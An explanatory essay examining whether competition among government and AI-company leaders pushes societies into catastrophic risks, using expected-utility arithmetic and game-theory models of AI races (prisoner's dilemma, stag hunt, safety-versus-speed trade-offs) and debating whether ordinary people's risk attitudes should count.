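# Does competition among elites make societies accept catastrophic risks, and should the average person's attitude to risk count?

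## What exactly is being claimed?

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a large share of humanity. The extreme case, existential risk, is a chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since the early Cold War, a few people have been able to expose everyone else to such risks. At first they were heads of government with nuclear weapons, and many researchers now include the heads of companies that build artificial intelligence. Here "elite" means only these decision-makers, and wealth or education alone does not make someone part of it.

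Some leaders have estimated the odds of catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who have mentioned chances of an AI catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies went on building the technology. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. A common explanation is that competition leaves the leaders little choice. Critics often complain that nobody asked the public, which also bears the risk.

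### Two claims in one

The explanation is an empirical claim that competition among elites makes societies run catastrophic risks they would otherwise refuse. Evidence about leaders, rivals and public attitudes could show it to be false. The complaint is a normative claim that the average person's attitude to risk should count when someone decides whether to run such a risk, and no experiment could settle it.

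Neither claim implies the other. If one company with a reckless owner had a monopoly on a dangerous technology, there would be no rivalry to blame, but we would still have to ask whether the public's attitude to risk should count. Someone could also agree that rivalry drives leaders to take terrible gambles and still want experts or elected officials to decide using their own judgment.

The normative claim is also limited to people's attitudes to risk. A risk attitude is how much a person dislikes or welcomes uncertainty, apart from what they think the odds are. Someone could leave estimating the odds entirely to engineers and still think the public should decide how much risk is too much. If most people know little about AI or missiles, that is a reason not to rely on their estimates of the danger, but it isn't a reason to disregard their attitude to it.

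### A coin toss and a war

The difference between odds and attitudes to risk is easiest to see with money. Suppose a woman has 100 dollars to last her the week, and a friend offers to toss a fair coin. She gains 50 dollars if it lands heads and loses 50 if it lands tails. On average she would still have 100 dollars, but many people in her place would decline because losing 50 dollars would hurt more than winning 50 would please them.

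Economists describe a person's attitude to risk by giving each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the outcome is worth to her. They multiply each utility by the probability of the outcome and add up the results. The sum is the gamble's expected utility, and a person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest sum. She is risk averse if she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average result.

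The strength of the aversion can also be expressed as a number. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula in which the utility of consuming an amount C is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), or the logarithm of C when θ equals 1. The parameter θ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With θ at 0, the woman does not care whether the coin is tossed. With θ at 1, the toss is worth the same to her as a sure 86.60 dollars, so she would pay up to 13.40 dollars to avoid it. With θ at 2, it is worth only 75 dollars. She believes the coin is fair in all three cases, so the differences come only from her attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner try values of θ from 0.7 to 2 and regard 1.5 as realistic.

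The same arithmetic applies to far larger stakes, and it exposes an ambiguity in the empirical claim. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe a new weapons program has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, but that without it they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They argue that rational leaders may take the 10 percent risk. Suppose victory has a utility of 1, extinction 0, and life after defeat some number d in between, and that the program brings victory if it doesn't kill everyone. Going ahead then has an expected utility of 0.9, and holding back has one of 0.01 + 0.99d, so going ahead is the better choice whenever d is below about 0.9.

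That condition is easy to meet. Many ordinary citizens would rate life under a conqueror at less than nine tenths of life after victory, so they would choose as their leaders do. The same citizens would presumably refuse a 10 percent chance of extinction for the sake of better weapons if there were no enemy. Whether a society "would otherwise refuse" a risk therefore depends on what the alternative to the gamble is. The empirical claim is plausible if the alternative is that all sides hold back, but if one side would be holding back alone, its leaders and citizens may not disagree at all. The choice also depends on what people believe about the enemy. If holding back means only a 20 percent chance of defeat, d has to fall below 0.5 before the gamble looks attractive.

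### Four reasons to launch

Even when leaders do take a risk that most people would refuse, rivalry is only one possible reason. Suppose a firm has bred a soil microbe to replace fertilizer, and its scientists estimate a 5 percent chance that the microbe will spread out of control and ruin harvests across the world. If the chief executive launches it anyway, rivalry may not be the reason.

Perhaps a competitor is about to release a similar microbe. Suppose each release carries an independent 5 percent chance of disaster. If both firms release, the chance is 9.75 percent. If the chief executive alone holds back, it is still 5 percent, and her firm goes out of business. Her competitor faces the same choice. Both may prefer that neither microbe be released, yet each does better to release if the other is going to. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by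 changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be good or bad. Growiec and Prettner liken the AI race to this kind of equilibrium, though a formal model is needed to work out when a race really is one. If the chief executive is releasing the microbe because of rivalry, a credible guarantee that the competitor will wait should stop the launch.

Or perhaps she minds risk less than other people do. In that case the guarantee would make no difference, and she would launch even with the whole market to herself. An observer could look for the same trait in choices where the odds are known and she has no rival, such as what she does with her own savings or how much she would pay to avoid a bet on a coin toss.

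She may also think that her scientists are wrong and that the true chance is one in a million. Even a very cautious person who believed that could launch without worry. If this mistaken belief was her reason for launching, she will stop once a new field trial persuades her that the scientists were right, even though the competitor is still there.

The remaining possibility is that most of the harm would fall on others. An externality is a harm that a decision imposes on people who did not make it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of emissions, where companies and individuals weigh their own profit and convenience while the climate damage falls on everyone. The microbe is a slightly odd case because a worldwide famine would be a shared catastrophe, one that strikes every competitor and bystander, whoever caused it. The chief executive would suffer too, but she weighs only her own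 life and fortune against her profits and ignores several billion other lives. If that is the reason, a law that made her firm insure in advance against the full damage should stop the launch, even if her rival, her temperament and her estimate of the odds stayed the same.

These tests are less clear-cut in practice. A high enough insurance premium would stop nearly anyone from launching, whatever their motive. Inferring motives from the act alone can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many research groups can each release something dangerous, the least risk-averse group may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose twenty firms could release the microbe and have no interest in beating one another. The one that releases it will probably be the boldest or the most optimistic. An outsider who sees a crowded field and a reckless act might well wrongly blame competition.

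The evidence from real leaders is mixed. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming whether he took part or not. This is roughly the rivalry explanation. He then added that even if it turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", which sounds more like a taste for risk. Both remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Some AI researchers, when asked why they go on, reply that China will get there first if their company stops. The essay argues that this may be a justification adopted after the decision, because people did not give this reason when OpenAI began.

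If Anyone Builds It puts more weight on beliefs than on incentives. On its account, founders of bold companies are selected for optimism, AI researchers have grown used to odds that would horrify a bridge engineer (who aims for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years), and some executives only half believe their own warnings. It denies that the people in charge are especially reckless, while Growiec and Prettner, in a brief passage, suspect that they are. The essay relies on public remarks and personal acquaintance, and it says that its account of what executives privately believe is a guess. Half-held belief would make the four explanations much harder to tell apart, because a leader who says "20 percent" but acts as if the figure were zero looks the same from outside as one who believes the 20 percent and does not mind.

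The four explanations do not cover every case, either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems replaced humanity. Someone who thinks that way may estimate the odds and dislike uncertainty about as much as most people do, but he disagrees with them about which outcomes are disasters.

### Hypercompetition and elite overproduction

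This account uses the word "hypercompetition" for the sort of rivalry in the microbe story, where an actor expects to lose its position if it delays at all. The word comes from business strategy. Richard D'Aveni, a professor at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, made it the title of a 1994 book, and Peters (1994), in *Tom Peters on ExcellenceNow It's Hypercompetition*, credits him with coining it. In the school's summary of the book, companies climb "escalation ladders" of move and countermove, on which they create an advantage, lose it and have to create another. D'Aveni advised firms to disrupt the market on purpose, take the short-lived gain and move on before competitors catch up. Ten years later, Torre (2004), in *Hypercompetition*, reported that D'Aveni and a colleague, L. G. Thomas, had argued from data on American manufacturing between 1950 and 2002 that hypercompetition was spreading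 fast.

The sense here keeps the speed of D'Aveni's but drops much of the rest. In D'Aveni's markets, a firm that loses a round loses profits and can try again, but after a shared catastrophe there may be no further round. The two senses also rest on nearly opposite assumptions about winning. If every lead is temporary, a firm loses relatively little by coming second, so it has less reason to gamble everything on being first. People who fear an AI race usually assume that a lead will last. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, expect small differences between advanced systems to compound until one system dominates the others. A desperate gamble could look sensible because of the prospect of permanent defeat, which D'Aveni's theory does not allow for.

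The contest at issue here is between people who already hold the top positions, and the danger is to everyone. For example, two governments with secure leaders could still race each other into a war. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, uses "elite overproduction" for a different problem, in which a society has more people trying to enter the elite than positions of power for them. Those who miss out resent their low standing, and he expects political instability within the society to follow. In 2010 he predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow and peak around 2020.

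### Which average person?

Both halves of the claim depend on what ordinary people would accept, and "the average person" can mean at least three things. Suppose five people each state the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still take a given gamble. Two answer zero, and the others answer 1, 4 and 45 percent. The mean cutoff is 10 percent, while the median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 1 percent. If the gamble carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the group should take it by the mean cutoff, but four of the five would vote against it.

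Political scientists call the person in the middle the median voter. If everyone votes on a single limit and prefers limits closer to their own cutoff, no other limit can beat the median voter's in a majority vote. The median is therefore a natural democratic reading of "the average person", but it leaves open which voters to count. The median American and the median person worldwide may have quite different cutoffs, and a shared catastrophe would affect both.

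Most economic models use a representative individual instead of either figure. This is a single imaginary person whose preferences stand in for everybody's. Growiec and Prettner suppose a benevolent planner who decides for humanity using one value of θ, which they choose in light of estimates for individuals. They warn that nobody knows how differences between people would combine into such a value. They also warn that θ governs both how evenly people like to spread their consumption over the years and how much existential risk they would bear. The finding that this individual would refuse a gamble is therefore deduced from a model of how people handle money, and a survey of actual people could contradict it.

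## Would competitors in a dangerous race all stop if they could?

In the story of the soil microbe, a credible guarantee that the competitor would wait was supposed to stop a firm from launching. The guarantee works if launching alone is so dangerous that the firm would rather nobody launched. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. If the firm still expects to benefit from launching alone, it will launch despite the guarantee, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

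Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts his partner to wait for the stag will wait too, but one who suspects that his partner has left should go after a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt rabbits, and both hunters prefer the first.

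Nuclear weapons can produce both games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with invented payoffs. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a country with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone gains 1, and one that goes without while its rival builds loses 2. If both build, each loses the 1 it spent. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both sides can retaliate, the decision to fire the weapons is a stag hunt. A country that attacks a peaceful rival loses 2 to the retaliation, so it prefers peace. If it expects an attack, it prefers to strike first, because destroying some of the enemy's missiles cuts its loss from 5 to 4. Peace therefore lasts as long as each side trusts the other not to fire.

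Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued earlier in 2026 that AI allows no such standoff, because building the system and using it are the same act. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an AI that works as intended. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The philosophy teacher replied with a short calculation.

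### When building alone stops paying

Two states could each build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and the first to do so will dominate the other. The winner gains W and the other state loses W. Each state loses D in a catastrophe, which has probability p whether one state builds or both do. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0.

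A state that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − p and loses D in a catastrophe with probability p, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD. This is positive only if p is below W/(W + D). If both states build, each is as likely to win the race as to lose it, so those payoffs cancel out and each state expects −pD. A state that holds back while its rival builds expects −(1 − p)W − pD.

With W at 1 and D at 9, the threshold is 10 percent. Here is what one state can expect at a risk below it and at a risk above it:

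| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

When the risk is 5 percent, both states would be better off if neither built, but an agreement to stop would collapse because each could gain 0.5 by building alone. When the risk is 20 percent, a state that broke the agreement would expect to lose 1.0, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build would expect to lose 1.8 if it builds too and 2.6 if it doesn't.

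The threshold W/(W + D) is also the highest risk at which a state would build if it knew that its rival wouldn't. Competition therefore pushes leaders past their own limits only when p is above the threshold. When p is below it, they would build even if they were certain that their rivals wouldn't, though they would regret it if their rivals built too.

The threshold depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. How bad losing would be does not affect it, because a state that builds alone cannot lose to anyone. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent, roughly where Ash put it. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a ratio of 9 as conservative, which puts the threshold no higher than the odds that Amodei and Musk have given. The paper concludes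 that, by the companies' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible.

This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because the post has no evidence on how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. A leader for whom catastrophe is only three times as bad as victory is good has a threshold of 25 percent. One reader replied that for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. A leader who thinks like that will put a very high value on victory.

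The calculation also assumes that both governments agree on p. In a stag hunt, one optimistic government is enough to make both build. Suppose one government puts p at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The optimistic one will build whatever the other does. The worried one can foresee this and builds too, because it expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from stopping alone.

Some competitors might not want to stop even if everyone else did. If losing does a state no harm, perhaps because the winner's technology spreads, then two racing states each expect (1 − p)W/2 − pD. With the same W and D, this is positive when p is below about 5.3 percent. Both sides then prefer racing to a joint halt, which game theorists call a deadlock. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks many actors in AI don't want to stop.

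Abraham and colleagues at RAND find a similar switch between games in their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt (they call it a coordination game) when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, accelerating alone gains a country 2 before subtracting c, so restraint is stable when c is above 2. Restraint means less here than in the post, though, because the countries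 only agree to go carefully and one of them still builds AGI.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts with a single round of competition between the United States and China. Both would grow most if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

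### Starting a race and joining one

If a state's rival is already building, the state's payoff is −pD if it joins and −(1 − p)W − pD if it abstains. Joining is better by (1 − p)W, which doesn't depend on D, the harm from a catastrophe. With a 20 percent risk and W = 1, joining is better by 0.8, even if the catastrophe would be a million times worse. This is because the second state's choice doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, only who wins if catastrophe is avoided. The prospect of a terrible enough catastrophe will therefore deter a state from starting a race, but not from following a rival into one.

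The finance scholar Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how this cancellation affects the timing of a launch. In standard investment economics, uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a firm can learn more before it commits its money. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, which is worth V and costs I to deploy. Deployment is safe with probability π, which rises as safety research continues. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, keeps a share S of the value. If deployment goes wrong, both lose D.

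The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). D drops out of this threshold because both players face the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

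For example, suppose deployment is safe with probability 80 percent and costs 0.1, D is 9, and the follower gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from a V of 0.125 to 2.375. If V is 1, the leader expects −1.1 and the follower −1.8, so each player hurries to deploy first and lose less. Raising D to 90 moves the top of the region to 22.6. Tan emphasizes this widening, but the players still deploy in exactly the same cases as before, and the only change is that more of those deployments have a negative expected payoff.

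He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first survives if its enemy is also deterred. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In his model of the AI race, holding back protects nobody.

Tan acknowledges that his model leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. He assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins. The two results are compatible, because the cancellation appears in both models once the rival is going ahead. But Tan's argument that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work also requires players to be nearly certain that their rivals won't stop.

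We can use the simple game to work out how certain a state must be that its rival will hold back. Let q be the probability the state assigns to this. Holding back is the better choice when q is greater than (1 − p)W/(pD). With a risk of 20 percent and D at 9, the state needs to be about 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back. With D at 99, it needs to be only 4 percent confident. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal until the state has no real doubt about what its rival will do.

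The same point applies to Tan's argument about "warning shots", smaller disasters such as a financial crash or a power failure caused by AI. Tan disagrees with the many people who expect one of these to frighten the competitors into cooperating. He argues that a higher estimate of D has no effect on the decision to deploy first, unless the shock is bad enough to make governments change the rewards and penalties. That follows if each side is sure that the other will carry on. But an accident could also change people's estimate of p. Two governments that moved from 5 percent to 20 percent would leave the prisoner's dilemma and enter the stag hunt, where an agreement can hold. They would still have to reach the agreement, but they would no longer be tempted to break it.

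Tan proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers above, his formula implies that the loser must get almost 49 percent of the prize before the players will wait as long as their joint interest requires. If winning brings the total dominance he assumes, it is hard to see who would make the winner pay. The players' joint interest also leaves out the billions of bystanders who would share the catastrophe.

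### Equal risk, one winner and the careful leader

The risk cancels out only if it is the same whether one state builds or two. People who worry about races usually think a second builder raises the risk, because they expect competitors to cut corners. Suppose the risk is 20 percent with one builder and 30 percent with two. Joining now yields −2.7 and abstaining still yields −2.6, so the second state should stay out and let its rival win. With these payoffs, an increase of about 9 percentage points is enough to reverse the decision, and if D were 99, an increase of less than 1 point would be enough. Abraham and colleagues list equal risk among the assumptions that could change their result.

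A similar problem affects Tan's model, in which safety improves with time. A player that deploys before its rival does so with less research done. Suppose a player can deploy now with an 80 percent chance of safety or let its rival deploy next year with a 90 percent chance. With the same payoffs as before, deploying now yields −1.1 and waiting yields −0.9, so waiting is better. The cancellation is exact only when the two launches would be equally safe, so it applies better to a race in which the rivals are days apart than to one in which they are years apart.

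*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of equal risk and equal ability. Each of two states can "race", with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pause", with none. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 in a winner-takes-all contest, and catastrophe is worth −C. When the states are evenly matched and the better one usually wins, the outcome changes at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between the two values, they are in a stag hunt, called "Trust" in the paper, where each does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, so in this model a large enough catastrophe does deter a state from following its rival into the race.

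This is because a state that pauses in this model still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and nothing goes wrong if it wins. Pausing here is closer to slow and careful development, since a state that really stopped would have no chance of winning.

Symmetrical models miss an outcome that can arise when competitors have unequal ability. Suppose one state's lead is large enough that it wins 88 percent of contests in which both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They also treat the race as a single decision that ends when somebody wins, and they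 expect that with more players a moratorium would be possible under fewer conditions.

All these models rely heavily on the assumption of a single winner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. In the comments below the post, its author grants that the game changes if the loser's system is also dangerous. If two systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of going wrong, as with the two microbes, the total risk is 36 percent. If winning and losing otherwise balance out, joining yields −3.24 and abstaining −2.6. Both states would then abstain, whatever each expected the other to do.

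Racing is more attractive to a competitor that really is more careful than its rivals, because withdrawing would leave the field to someone more likely to cause a catastrophe. Tan shows that when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the gain from leading grows by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, an addition he calls the "saviour premium". If the difference is ten percentage points, the premium is 0.9 when D is 9 and 9 when D is 90, so players who fear the catastrophe more have a stronger reason to race.

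Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' work in roughly these terms, according to Tan. Each could be sincere, but they cannot all be right that their own company is the safest. If a competitor believed that a rival was more careful, the sign in the same formula would be reversed, and the competitor would have reason to step aside.

### The case for racing and a reply to it

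Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a race between states in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still a serious contender. In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He considered an arms-control treaty fanciful because if both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also understand that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and each would be tempted to abandon the treaty and race ahead.

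Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger. One heading in his essay, listed in a course guide from Aalborg University, reads "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make the technology safe, while one that is level with its rival cannot. This is the careful-leader argument applied to a whole country, and the simple game does not include it.

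Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a state about to lose the race has a strong motive to go to war. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the technology and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt, and that cooperation is in each state's own interest.

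Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply at greater length that solving the technical problem of making an AI do what its builders intend would prevent only one of the catastrophes they consider. Someone could still misuse an obedient AI, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Competitive pressure could also lead people to gradually hand over control to obedient AIs. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time, and racing leaves less time to make them. *Against racing to AGI* applies the same reasoning to safety research. Advocates of racing say that researchers need advanced systems to study, but if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

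They also doubt that winning would be so decisive. An AI far ahead of its rivals might let one country dominate, but a slight lead might not be enough, and a large lead is hard to keep. They put the security of AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop the most capable state hackers. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He meant it as a call for better security, but if thieves can close the gap, being first is worth less.

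Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument with four payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The first shows the prisoner's dilemma as advocates of racing see it, with racing alone worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 to reflect its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive victory. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

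The result depends almost entirely on that last change. Before it, a state that raced would do as well as one that held back if its rival also held back, and better if its rival raced, so holding back would never be the better choice. A reader who doubts that cooperation is worth so much could therefore reject the argument. But the paper applies the dangers of haste only to mutual racing, although a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. Lowering the payoff for racing alone even slightly below 3 would produce the stag hunt without any extra benefit from cooperation.

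They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that will race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. In 2025 they saw no full race to AGI between states. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. If they were right, an American push to reach AGI first might itself have started a race. This part of the case dates quickly, and by May 2026 Tan was taking the race between the United States and China as his starting point.

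The reply weakens Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties. He imagines two governments that take the danger seriously, and they may find that breaking a treaty to race ahead alone isn't worth the risk. He also points to the poor record of climate agreements and considers AI a harder problem. But a country can usually gain by burning coal while others cut back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the failure of climate treaties is weak evidence about an agreement that nobody wants to break alone. A more serious obstacle to a treaty is that one government may suspect the other of being less afraid than it claims.

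### What inspectors can do in each game

Verification, which means checking whether the other side is keeping its word, can be enough on its own in a stag hunt, because a state that is confident that its rival will keep its word has no wish to cheat. The formula for q gives the confidence the state needs. With D at 9, this is about 44 percent when the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and about 81 percent when the risk is 12 percent. At the 10 percent threshold, the state needs complete certainty. At 5 percent, the formula gives a figure above 200 percent, so no amount of reassurance is enough. The state is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that its rival has stopped only shows it that it can win unopposed.

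Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement that makes cheating worse for them than complying. At a risk of 5 percent, the gain from cheating is 0.5. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be greater than 1, and it has to arrive before the cheat has won. Verification still matters, because nobody can punish a violation they haven't noticed. Abraham and colleagues stress verification for contests with many rounds, where the threat of future retaliation can keep patient rivals honest.

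Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond economic sanctions. They also discuss a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, as a penalty for building it. But if AI companies became very good at resisting cyberattacks, the only credible threat left might be to fire missiles at a data center, possibly one in a country with nuclear weapons.

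Inspection has practical limits too. The largest computing centers are hard to hide, but as methods improve, developers may need less hardware and become harder to watch. Inspectors may also learn secrets that a country wants to keep from its rivals.

Even accurate inspection can backfire late in the race. Early on, as Tan points out, news that a rival is years away lets the leader relax and work on safety. Near the end, news that the leader is about to succeed may push its rival to deploy an unsafe system at once. Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint gets harder as AGI comes closer. In one version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose that if AGI arrives, the advantage of accelerating exceeds the added danger by 1 unit. When AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in a round, a country will keep to the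 normal pace if that earns it just over 0.05 units more per round than accelerating would. When the chance is 50 percent, the normal pace has to earn it more than 1 extra unit per round.

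## Do more rivals, larger prizes or more money make a race more dangerous?

In most of the games so far, the chance of catastrophe was fixed and competitors could only decide whether to race. Developers also decide how careful to be while racing, and rivalry may affect that decision. The word "hypercompetition" implies that more intense contests are more dangerous, but this depends on what makes them intense. Larger prizes raise the risk in nearly every model, and so does making a small lead more likely to settle who wins. The effects of extra rivals and extra money depend on the model's assumptions.

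### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Later work often returns to this model. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. The losing teams' safety makes no difference because those teams never finish.

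A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore zero if µ is larger than en, and otherwise 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams n and the hostility between them e.

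Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
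| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. If the gap between the top two teams is Δ, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it.

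A larger prize makes a race more dangerous by raising e, the hostility between teams. In the two-state game of the previous section, victory was worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9. Those values give a hostility of only 0.2, and two fully informed teams would run a 19 percent risk of catastrophe. If victory were worth 3 and defeat −3, with catastrophe still at −9, hostility would be 0.5 and the risk 42 percent. At 9 and −9, the risk would be 67 percent.

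Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces the risk. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to study a proposal that AI firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every firm pledged half the prize to causes it valued as highly as its own profits, hostility would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the risk for two fully informed teams from 67 to 42 percent. Firms gain most from the pledge when the race is most dangerous. As with Tan's proposal to share the prize, someone would have to make the winner pay.

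### Does a crowded field raise the risk?

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When µ is 5, so that skill counts for much more than cutting corners, and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If instead everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

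*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety, instead of a fixed capability. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to be catastrophic, but delays its arrival. When several firms split a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

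Suppose, for example, that a single firm has 100 units to spend. With no rivals to overtake, it might put 30 into speed and 70 into safety. If four firms instead have 25 units each and put 15 into speed, total spending on speed doubles to 60, and whichever firm wins has spent only 10 on safety.

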